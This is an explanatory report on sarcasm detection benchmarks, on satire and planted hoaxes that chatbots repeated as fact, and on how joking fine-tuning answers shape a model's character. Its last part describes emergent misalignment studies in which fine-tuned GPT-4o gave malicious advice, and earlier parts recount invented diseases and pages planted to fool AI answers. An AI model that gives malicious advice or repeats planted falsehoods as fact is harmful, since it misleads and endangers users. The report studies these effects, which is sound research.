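The iSarcasm dataset comes from Twitter users who each supplied links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had posted, explained why the first was sarcastic, and reworded it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist threw out the cases where the explanation didn't hold up. The final collection contains 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets. None has a sarcasm hashtag, so a search for hashtags would have missed them all. For 459 of the tweets, three outside readers also voted on whether each was sarcastic.

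| | Readers' verdict: sarcastic | Readers' verdict: sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Writer was sincere | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They also often disagreed with one another, with pairs of readers scoring between 0.36 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

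One tweet in the collection thanks an author for being so entertaining at a book signing and mentions that the person tweeting caught their flight. According to the explanation, the author had berated this person at the signing for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch. A stranger couldn't work that out from the tweet and could easily misread it.

Labels from writers also have weaknesses. People choose which tweets to submit, and may pick the ones they remember or are proud of. Nearly all the contributors lived in Britain or the United States. The survey also fixed the ratio of sarcastic to sincere tweets, so the collection can't show how common sarcasm is. The biggest drawback is that nobody can ask the people who wrote a billion web pages what they meant. A chatbot's developer is better placed, because the user is still there. Right after an ambiguous remark, the chatbot could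 ask a small sample of users whether they were satisfied.

People sometimes point out, without being asked, that a post was sarcastic. *Reactive supervision* searches for these remarks and uses them to label the earlier post. The sarcasm is labelled as intended if the remark comes from the post's writer and as perceived if it comes from someone else. *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* describes a collection of about 35,000 tweets built with an extended version of this method. A feedback log could be searched in the same way for messages like "I was being sarcastic", though users will mostly send these after the chatbot has misunderstood them.

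Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected both kinds of label for the same remarks. They asked people to imagine talking to a friend or colleague called Steve, who was being silly or annoying in many of the situations. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own a plant, and one participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The participants learned that they had to rate their own sarcasm only after they had answered everything. Other people then rated the same replies. The participants counted 31% of about 7,000 replies as sarcastic and the outside raters 34%, but the two groups didn't necessarily pick the same replies. This collection is the closest of those described here to chatbot feedback, because it consists of direct replies to somebody who has often just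 done something annoying.

### What a detector learns from readers

Training a detector means adjusting it until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Suppose $x$ is the text and $V$ is the readers' verdict. With enough examples, the detector's output approaches

$$P(V = \text{sarcastic} \mid x)$$

which is the probability that readers like these would call this text sarcastic. The writer's intention doesn't appear in the formula. If the readers saw only the text, the intention could influence their verdict only through the words on the page, so whatever the writer left out is missing from the labels as well. Collecting more of the same labels brings the detector closer to the readers' habits, including their mistakes. A detector that copied the iSarcasm readers perfectly would score 100% on their labels while missing 30% of the sarcasm the writers intended.

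Such labels are still useful, because readers know a lot about how people write and recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets. They are the better choice for predicting how an audience will take something. For the folder remark, though, the developer wants to know whether the user was pleased, and a reader's impression is only evidence about that.

A detector can also look better when it is trained and tested on outside raters' impressions. Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on the replies to Steve, once with the writers' labels and once with the raters'. Each model scored three to five points higher with the raters' labels. One reason may be that the raters and the models both had to rely on what was visible in the text. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, a later study by Jang and Frassinelli, found that sarcasm was more likely to be missed when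 the speaker's annoyance didn't match the sarcasm in the remark. Large language models also did worse on these cases.

### Language models as detectors

Two figures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of sarcastic texts that it catches, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. Researchers often combine them into a single score, F1, which is high only when both are high:

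$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline for large models, tested eleven of them on six collections of texts. It concluded that they were still behind smaller models, such as RoBERTa, trained specifically to detect sarcasm. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the large models. Given two labelled examples before each text, it scored 0.80 and 0.77 on two collections of forum arguments but only 0.52 on tweets labelled by their authors.

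The low score is partly due to how few sarcastic tweets the test contained. The author-labelled test had 299 tweets, and the published percentages imply that 38 of them were sarcastic. GPT-4 Turbo caught 34 of the 38 but also flagged 58 of the 261 sincere tweets (22%), which gives a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 37%. On the larger forum collection, it caught 86% of the sarcasm and wrongly flagged about 37% of the sincere posts, so it was worse at telling the two apart there. Its F1 score was still higher because half of the forum posts were sarcastic, which left a smaller share of sincere posts to flag wrongly.

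The comparison with the smaller models may also be unfair. The large models' F1 scores are for the sarcastic class alone, while the smaller models' scores seem to be averages over the sarcastic and sincere classes. Averaged the same way, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the author-labelled tweets would be about 0.70, higher than RoBERTa's 0.64.

The study does show that the models of 2024 were too quick to label tweets sarcastic. Claude 3 Haiku caught 37 of the 38 sarcastic tweets, but it flagged about three-quarters of all the tweets in the test. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step raised its false alarms from 58 to 97, and it caught 33 sarcastic tweets instead of 34. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people grasp sarcasm as a whole and that logical steps don't help. Another possibility is that a model told to reason about whether a tweet is sarcastic will look for a contradiction, and most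 tweets contain something that could pass for one. In PILAPS, by contrast, step-by-step prompts slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings. The PILAPS questions are about what a speaker meant, whereas the question in the tweet test mentions sarcasm.

Newer and cheaper models can do very well on clear cases. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had two models write 1,000 short posts about academic research. In the sarcastic posts, the writer overpraises a weak result, for example by claiming to be deeply impressed by a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Three leading models labelled every post independently, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed. The best low-cost models matched these labels 97% to 99% of the time, and several could process 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

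The average was much lower. On the half of the test with equal numbers of each type of post, the 59 models caught 52% of the sarcastic criticism on average, but recognised between 93% and 96% of each of the other types, including sincere praise. Only 11 of the 59 recognised the sarcasm in the post about the 0.8-point gain, and the rest labelled it as genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, caught just 4% of the sarcasm in a harder set of 500 posts. A developer using a model like that would record almost every sarcastic complaint of this kind as a compliment.

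Other recent work tries to improve how a model arrives at its answer. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a large model write many lines of reasoning about clips with words, sound and pictures. They train a smaller model on the reasoning that reached the correct label, then use reinforcement learning to reward explanations based on evidence in the clip. They report that this kind of training can improve detection. But if the label is a reader's impression, the method selects reasoning that justifies the impression, however well that reasoning fits the evidence.

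Some systems divide the work among several copies of a model. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) assigns the literal meaning, the context, what people would normally expect, and the speaker's intention to separate agents, and combines their results with a small classifier. *RAM-SD* (2026) argues that a single model with one fixed approach is poorly suited to sarcasm, and combines specialised agents with a search for relevant material. This division resembles Grice's list of what a hearer relies on, and it may help a model that has the necessary information but fails to use it. It can't help with the book-signing tweet unless one of the agents can find out what happened at the signing.

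### From one collection to another

Sarcasm in a debate forum doesn't sound much like sarcasm between friends. Jang and Frassinelli trained small models on one of four collections and tested them on the others: the replies to Steve, television dialogue, forum arguments and author-labelled tweets. RoBERTa trained on the forum arguments scored 0.80 on that collection but between 0.39 and 0.54 on the other three, where guessing would give about 0.5.

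The forum posts were angry and full of swear words, the tweets were often self-deprecating, and the replies to Steve were mostly friendly mockery with a lot of "OK" and "yes". BERT, another small model, relied on different kinds of words depending on which collection it had trained on. So a detector trained on forum arguments may have learned to spot hostility, which wouldn't help much with a polite user who writes "Great job" sarcastically.

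Some low scores in the study aren't failures of transfer, because the model had learned little to begin with. RoBERTa scored only 0.44 on television dialogue and 0.42 on the tweets even when it had trained on them. Models trained on the replies to Steve transferred best overall, but their scores on other datasets were still poor, usually between 0.5 and 0.6.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports a milder case. A model trained on forum posts scored 0.79 on posts of the same kind and 0.64 on tweets. Much of that drop seems to come from the tweets being harder, because a model trained on the tweets themselves scored only 0.69. Training on forum posts instead of tweets therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.15 drop.

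Large models don't depend on a single collection in this way, but they have learned more from some kinds of English than from others. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gathered reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English and had native speakers of each variety label them. Models did worse on the Indian texts, which *BESSTIE* notes contain more dialect features and more mixing with other languages. Models trained on the Australian or British texts also transferred poorly to the Indian ones. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that this drop in performance was especially large for sarcasm.

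*Small Wins Big* (2026) found that a small model trained to detect sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, beat larger general models. The general models saw each sentence by itself and had to answer with a single label, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with more context. Still, a developer who checks a detector only on American English may misread Indian users' feedback more often than other users', and the overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it.

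### When sarcasm is rare

Most test collections contain far more sarcasm than ordinary text does. In the earlier example, where 2% of posts were sarcastic, even a good detector was wrong about most of the messages it flagged. A weaker detector facing rarer sarcasm does much worse. Suppose that 1% of comments are sarcastic, and that a detector catches 80% of the sarcasm and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. Out of 10,000 comments, 100 are sarcastic and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sincere comments. Only 80 of its 1,070 detections are right, a precision of 7.5%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is sarcastic, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of sincere texts wrongly flagged, then

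$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If half the texts in a test were sarcastic, the same detector would have a precision of 89%. The table gives the formula's results for GPT-4 Turbo on the author-labelled tweets and for the human readers of iSarcasm.

| | Sarcasm caught | Sincere texts wrongly flagged | Precision if 50% are sarcastic | Precision if 1% are sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
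| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 89% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 22% | 80% | 3.9% |
| Human readers, Oprea and Magdy | 70% | 13% | 84% | 5.0% |

The last column is a projection, and people would probably become less suspicious after reading a few hundred sincere comments in a row. Even so, replacing the detector with careful human readers wouldn't solve the problem. For half of its sarcasm flags to be correct when 1% of comments are sarcastic, the detector in the worked example would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of sincere comments to about 0.8%.

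Whether a precision of 7.5% matters depends on what happens to the flagged text. If the developer is filtering a large corpus and deletes everything flagged, the share of sarcasm falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but the filter also removes a tenth of the sincere comments. A developer with text to spare might accept that. But the sincere comments removed, rather than being a random sample, would be the kinds the detector misclassifies, such as enthusiastic praise, heated political arguments, or comments in a variety of English that it handles poorly.

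Reversing every label that a sarcasm detector flags can add more errors to a feedback log than it removes. If 100 of 10,000 messages that look like praise are sarcastic, labelling them all as praise leaves 100 wrong labels. If a detector flags 80 of the sarcastic messages and 990 sincere ones, relabelling all of these as complaints leaves 1,010 wrong labels, made up of the 990 sincere messages and the 20 sarcastic ones the detector missed. Reversing a label improves the log on average only when the message is more likely than not to be sarcastic.

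Setting the flagged messages aside is much safer. The remaining 8,930 messages include only 20 sarcastic ones. Reviewers who read the flagged messages will find about one sarcastic message in every 13, compared with one in 100 in the full log, so the detector can save them a lot of time even though it is far too unreliable to correct labels.

The developer can also look where sarcasm is more common. Praise that comes straight after the chatbot has deleted a folder or crashed a program is much more likely to be sarcastic than praise in general. If 30% of such messages were sarcastic, the detector in the worked example would reach 77% precision without any changes. The 30% is illustrative, and the detector's error rates might differ on these messages, but a developer can estimate all these figures by having people read a few hundred of the messages along with the conversations.

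### Why the scores differ so much

The best model in PILAPS answered 97% of written irony questions correctly, but scores on sarcasm corpora are usually far lower. This is partly because the corpora make the task harder in ways unrelated to the models. Some models may also understand irony in tests but not in real life.

The most obvious is missing context. An irony question includes the fact that the children are fighting in the back of the car, whereas a corpus may contain only the father's remark. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes a task made from SARC comments. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* notes that many comments in SARC's balanced test set make sense only with the picture or article that people were discussing. The task uses only comments that were at least 100 characters long and had a reply, which left 679 out of 64,666. Models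 had to classify three comments at once and get all three right. The best score was 38.5%, against 12.5% for guessing. If the errors are independent, 38.5% corresponds to about 73% accuracy on each comment.

People are good at recognising sarcasm on Reddit when they can see the whole thread. Khodak and colleagues gave five people pairs of replies to the same comment and asked which one its writer had marked with "/s". Individually they were right 82% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Voting may have helped because one of the five might recognise a video game or football manager that others didn't. On politics, which all of them knew about, it improved the result by only two percentage points. So background knowledge appears to matter as well as the thread.

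However, when Jang and Frassinelli added the preceding conversation, their models' scores on familiar datasets rose by at most about three points. The models were small and briefly trained, so they may not have been able to use the added context, but the result is a reason not to assume that context will fix every detector.

Disputed labels also limit the scores models can reach. The iSarcasm readers, presumably competent speakers of English, reached an F1 of only 0.62 against the writers' labels, so a model that scores about the same isn't necessarily bad at irony. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, "i love doing laundry" is labelled sarcastic and "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" is labelled non-sarcastic. All three models they examined got the second one wrong, as many people would.

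Haman's test removes both problems, since each post contains the clue that reveals the sarcasm and three models had to agree on the label. The best models' scores rise to nearly 100%. This fits the idea that context and labels explain much of the gap but doesn't prove it, because the posts are also artificial and the models newer. The instructions for writing the posts asked for ones that people would find easy to interpret, and the three judges rejected only 18 of 518 candidates for the balanced half, so there were few borderline cases to begin with. Context and labels also can't explain why some models caught hardly any sarcasm even on this test.

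If a model has to label a message either sarcastic or sincere, a wrong answer doesn't show whether it misunderstood the message or lacked information. *Nek Minit* (2025), which tests explanations of Australian and Indian sarcasm, lets a model answer that it needs more context. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) gave twelve models posts that combined text and pictures, and the models often chose a neutral option when one was added. A developer could add a similar option when labelling feedback and leave the undecided messages out of training. It may also be better to ask whether the user got what they wanted than whether the message is sarcastic. People may disagree about whether a rueful joke about a lost folder is sarcasm, but they would more easily agree that the user is unhappy about losing it.

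A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give a current model the replies to Steve, with and without the situations, and score it separately on the replies where the writer and the outside raters agreed and on those where they didn't. If the model did well on the agreed replies when the situation was included but badly on the rest, the corpora would be mostly at fault. If it did badly even on the agreed replies with the situation included, the model would be mostly at fault.

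## Jokes and satire in web text: when they come back as facts

Some jokes on the web make claims about subjects that people might later look up. A language model can repeat a satirical article about eating rocks as nutritional advice to someone who has never seen the article and so can't tell that it was a joke.

### Learned in training or fetched for the question

A joke on a web page can get into a chatbot's answer by two routes. The first is pretraining, which uses the page's text to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model doesn't consult the page again. The second is a search tool. When somebody asks a question, the software searches the web and gives passages from the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The weights stay the same, but the answer could change if the search results do.

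A company can block a joke page from its search tool in an afternoon. If the model learned the joke in training, the company has to train the model further or filter the claim out of its answers, and may never find out which pages the claim came from.

A joke's date is often the quickest clue to whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through search. Companies usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot that repeats a joke posted yesterday almost certainly found it through search. An old joke could have come from either source, so a tester can switch off the search tool and ask again several times, since answers vary. If the error persists, it doesn't depend on search. A tester who controls the page can also change a detail, such as a number, and see whether the answer changes.

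Links are weaker evidence because an AI answer sometimes links to a page that doesn't contain the information, as the reporter Thomas Germain points out in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

The chatbot may also have made the claim up. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes Google's AI making up answers about phrases that users had invented. To check for this, the tester can ask about a similar name that appears nowhere online. If the chatbot confidently describes that name too, its first answer may not have come from the joke page.

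### Glue, rocks and Google's explanation

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. One suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a Reddit user's post from 11 years earlier. Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (2024) reported that another Overview recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently because of an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

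404 Media connected the glue answer with Google's payments for Reddit's data and concluded that things people post at random were poisoning the AI. A couple of weeks after the launch, Google gave a different account, saying that AI Overviews work together with its search ranking and were built to show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer clearly came from fetched text, since it linked to the website of a geological software company that had republished the satire. The glue answer probably did too, but an 11-year-old comment could also have been in the model's training data, and Google didn't publish a test with search switched off.

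Google argued that this design generally keeps AI Overviews from making things up. That may be true, but a model that faithfully follows its sources will also repeat jokes as fact when the source is a satirical site like The Onion.

The company also explained why the joke ranked so well. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed it. Google calls this a data void. The same thing can happen in training. Suppose $q$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, and $s$ is the kind of source a passage comes from. A network that has learned to predict web text, without being told where each passage came from, gives the answer a probability of

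$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(y \mid q, s)$$

If nine out of ten passages on eating rocks are satirical and recommend one rock a day, and the tenth advises against it, the network would recommend a daily rock 90% of the time. Nine satirical passages would hardly matter for a question that thousands of serious pages answer. A real chatbot should do better than the formula predicts, because it has learned from other text that people can't digest rocks and its developers have trained it further to give true answers. But the formula shows why the risk depends on satire's share of the text about a particular question rather than its share of the whole web.

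Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on satire and humour in AI Overviews, and restrictions on forum posts that could give misleading advice. It didn't publish error rates from before and after, so its account doesn't show how much each change helped. The only rate it gave was for content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, which it found on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, and a silly answer about pizza might not count as a violation. Viral screenshots aren't a good measure either, because people faked many of them. According to Google, the widely shared Overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant never appeared.

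Showing fewer Overviews avoids some errors, but also removes good answers. Roytburg cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches showing Overviews fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the numbers, and BrightEdge's sample of searches may not have been typical.

Reporting on the joke also became a source of the bad advice. The Verge found that a search for how much glue to put on pizza still produced the glue advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. The article was sincere but contained the joke, so a filter that removed every satirical page would have left it in place. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches in June 2024, no Overview appeared.

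### An eye condition that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she invented a condition, bixonimania, and left traces of it online to see where they would turn up. Sufferers supposedly get pink eyelids from the blue light of screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it.

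*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), whose lead author is the fictional L. Izgubljenovic, has a sober abstract that puts the condition's frequency at about 1 in 90,000 people and describes a program that detects it with 92% accuracy. The results section calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The paper thanks a professor at The Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and has "an r-BS design" in its title. Osmanovic Thunström says the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the authors' university doesn't exist.

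The abstracts contain clues too, but only for readers who know the subject. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red. The second mentions Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. A person or program that saw only the abstracts could miss the joke.

It worked better than Osmanovic Thunström had expected. She had thought some kind of filter would keep the preprints out. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises what the journal Nature reported in April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions put to the chatbots named bixonimania,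 while others described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and talked about screens and blue light. This makes the error less alarming, though a worried person could easily have the same conversation.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the case mainly as a lesson about training data, especially Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use. The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from somewhere else. The server posted the first preprint on 26 April 2024 and the second on 6 May. A model answering in April could hardly have been trained on either one, and the blog posts were only a few months old at most. The chatbots may have fetched the text, or elaborated on a name and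 a cause already given in the questions. By 2025, when ChatGPT was still suggesting the condition, training on the planted text had become possible as well. She also mentions live web access as a source of the problem, but her account doesn't separate the two routes.

People repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with severe discoloration averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for mild cases. This fitted well with the claim that screens cause bixonimania, which their article described as "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis, with further research under way. The journal Cureus published the article in November 2024.

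The editor retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (2026), the notice, gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice doesn't show whether they had read the preprint, relied on its abstract, or taken the sentence from a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since the citation gave them a peer-reviewed source, but she didn't report their answers from before and after the article appeared. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

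Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told Nature in March 2026 that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Two answers are too few to test that claim, and they could differ because of chance, a change of model, or whether ChatGPT searched the web each time.

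The case shows that obvious jokes don't reliably stop a chatbot from repeating a claim. It doesn't show whether they make any difference, because Osmanovic Thunström didn't plant a second invented disease in papers without jokes for comparison. The reference to Starfleet Academy may have stopped some systems from repeating the claim, and no one would have noticed. Her published accounts also don't give the share of questions that produced the error.

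A better experiment would use perhaps thirty invented conditions. Researchers could describe ten in sober papers and ten in papers full of jokes, and leave the last ten unpublished. They would ask several chatbots about all thirty, with search on and off, soon after publication and again once newly trained models were released. Comparing the answers about conditions from the sober and joking papers would measure the effect of the jokes. The unpublished names would show how often chatbots make something up. The researchers would also need to choose harmless conditions and remove the papers afterwards, since the retracted article shows how easily a test like this can spread.

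### Jokes that lose their labels

Ben Black runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran and used to publish a fake story every April Fools' Day. In 2020, he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but a national news site had copied it by the next day and never took it down. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reports that on 1 April 2025 he found the record stated as fact in an AI Overview. Google had limited satire in the feature almost a year earlier. Black's label probably didn't help because it stayed on his own site when the story was copied.

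Labelling a page as fiction doesn't always stop a model from repeating it as fact either. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI Thinks SCP Horror Monsters Are Real* describes AI Overviews that treated characters from SCP, a collaborative horror-fiction project, as real. It cites a Futurism investigation that found at least 20 queries that produced such answers, although the SCP site and Wikipedia label the material as fiction. One SCP story is about a toaster that people can only describe in the first person, and the Overview answered in the first person as the toaster.

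The Decoder reports a similar error with "Kyloren's syndrome", a disease that a neuroscience writer had invented as satire years earlier. Google's AI presented it as a real condition and left out everything that showed it was a joke. An ordinary Google search returned the original paper, which was clearly a fake.

In 2026, Germain tested how little it takes to fool these systems. He posted a page on his website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place at an invented South Dakota contest. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, so they must have fetched the page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, either because it was more discerning or slower to find the page.

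When Gizmodo later asked the same question, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions, then, when Gizmodo asked for real information, described Germain's ranking as misleading or humorous. Germain had also posted a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for the officers while interviewing Germain, an AI Overview described two of the invented officers as real.

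A system may pass a famous test like the hot-dog question without having improved much in general, because the web now contains articles explaining the hoax and the company may have corrected that one answer. Questions about putting glue on pizza or eating rocks have the same weakness. To find out how a current system handles satire, a developer should test it with jokes that no journalist has written about.

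### Keeping jokes out of the answers

Developers can remove satire, record where text came from, give some sources more weight than others, or check a claim before repeating it. The table gives a judgement of whether these remedies would have stopped each joke, inferred from how the joke spread and not from tests. Recording and weighting sources share a column because they fail in much the same cases.

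| Joke | Remove known satire and fiction sites | Favour reliable kinds of source | Require independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue, in a forum comment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rocks, copied to a company's site | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Bixonimania, in preprints and then a journal | No | Only before the journal article | Only if it traces the citation |
| Roundabouts, copied by a news site | No | No | Only if it recognises copies |
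| Hot dogs, on a personal site | No | Yes | Yes |
| SCP monsters, on a fiction site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A list of known satire sites is easy to apply and would remove The Onion, but it would miss jokes on forums and satirical articles copied to other sites. A satire detector could search for those, although jokes, like sarcasm, are rare enough that much of the text it removed would probably be sincere.

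Removing satire from the training text may also make a model worse at recognising it. The model would have fewer examples of how a deadpan news story exaggerates, so it could be more likely to treat an Onion article that its search tool returns as factual. The evidence for this is indirect. Models tend to do worse on sarcasm in varieties of English that they have probably seen less of, which suggests that exposure matters. To measure the effect, researchers could train two small models on the same text, one with satire and one without, then test how often each repeats jokes as facts and how well each recognises new satire. Google's limits on satire in AI Overviews don't carry this risk, because they control what the system uses in an answer and needn't change what the model learns from.

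Source tagging, also called metadata conditioning, keeps satire in the training data. The developer puts a short label, such as the site's address, in front of each document during training. The network can then learn $P(y \mid q, s)$ for each kind of source instead of one blend. Asked about eating rocks, it should recommend one a day if the question carries a satire label, and advise against it if the label is that of a medical reference work. The network can still use the satire to learn to recognise satire, and the labels add little text.

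This is appealing in theory, but none of the cases above tests it, and they show where it could go wrong. A site's address records where somebody published a text, not how the writer meant it. Reddit has both jokes and excellent advice under one address. The rocks article would have been labelled with a geological company's address, and bixonimania eventually with a medical journal's. A model that had learned to trust those labels might believe the jokes more firmly than a model trained without them. The developer also has to decide which label to use when the model answers, since a user's question doesn't come with one.

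Giving reliable sources more weight has a similar problem. In training, the developer can show the model those documents more often, and a search tool can rank them higher. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because she knew that systems rank universities highly. Weighting is also weakest in a data void. If satire outnumbers serious text nine to one and the developer gives it a tenth of the weight, satire still makes up 47% of the weighted text on that question. If there is no serious text, satire makes up 100% at any weight above zero. Weighting also reduces the influence of useful amateur knowledge. Google calls forums a great source of first-hand information, and a rule strict enough to exclude the glue comment would also exclude many good answers about cooking.

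Checking a claim when somebody asks about it can catch jokes from either route. The simplest check is to read the whole document, because the sentence admitting that bixonimania was made up comes well after the abstract. The system can also ask the model whether the page is serious. The best current models answer written irony questions almost perfectly, so a capable one should recognise that a mention of the USS Enterprise is a joke, but a cheaper model that summarises pages in a fraction of a second may not.

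The next step is to look for confirmation. A system that only counts pages would find two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article on bixonimania, all traceable to one team. The system needs to follow the citations and count separate origins. It also has to use the corrections it finds. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the same material. Those claims weren't mainly jokes, but the result suggests that publishing a correction isn't enough to stop a model from repeating an error.

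These checks take time and extra searches, and a strict rule would reject some true claims. A real disease described in only one case report would fail the same test as bixonimania. The chatbot can tell the user how little evidence there is. "One paper describes this condition, and I can't find any other evidence that it exists" would be an honest answer about either condition, and it would give the user a reason to open the paper.

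## Joking answers in fine-tuning data: what character the model infers

Unlike satire on a web page, a joke among the example answers in a fine-tuning set shows the model what it should say itself. Suppose a user asks the assistant to tidy a folder, and the example answer is the joke "Done, I deleted everything!" The model could learn the false fact that tidying a folder means emptying it, or it could learn to wisecrack when people ask for help. It could also learn that the assistant it should imitate doesn't mind destroying people's files.

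The worst outcome would be for the model to learn bad intent, because that could affect requests that have nothing to do with folders. The closest experiments mostly trained models on wrong answers rather than jokes, so applying their results to jokes is partly guesswork.

### What an answer suggests about the speaker

Pretraining exposes a network to text by careful experts, comedians, bullies and fictional villains, and to predict that text well it has to pick up how each of them talks. One way to think about the result is as a mixture of characters, much like the mixture of sources behind an answer about eating rocks. Fine-tuning favours the characters who would have given the example answers. In the simplest version of this idea, a character $c$ who starts with weight $P(c)$ has, after $n$ examples with requests $q_i$ and answers $a_i$, a weight proportional to

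$$P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q_i, c)$$

Suppose the mixture starts as 98% helpful assistant, 1.9% joker and 0.1% saboteur, and that their chances of giving an answer like "Done, I deleted everything!" are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, respectively. After two such examples, the joker has 98% of the weight and the helpful assistant less than 1%. The saboteur's weight rises thirteenfold, to 1.3%.

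Now suppose the two answers are slightly wrong doses of a medicine. A joker would hardly ever give one, because nobody would get the joke. If the joker's chance of giving such an answer falls to 1 in 1,000 and the others' chances stay the same, the probability that the character is a saboteur becomes 71%.

These figures are invented, and a network doesn't contain a tidy list of characters. The picture is still useful because it suggests that an obvious joke and a subtle error could teach a model different things, even if they are equally false.

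### Wrong advice and sarcastic characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model.

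Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling somebody never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked it 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The copies trained on wrong answers in any field gave malicious, illegal or unethical advice, while those trained on correct answers didn't. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money to somebody who needed cash quickly.

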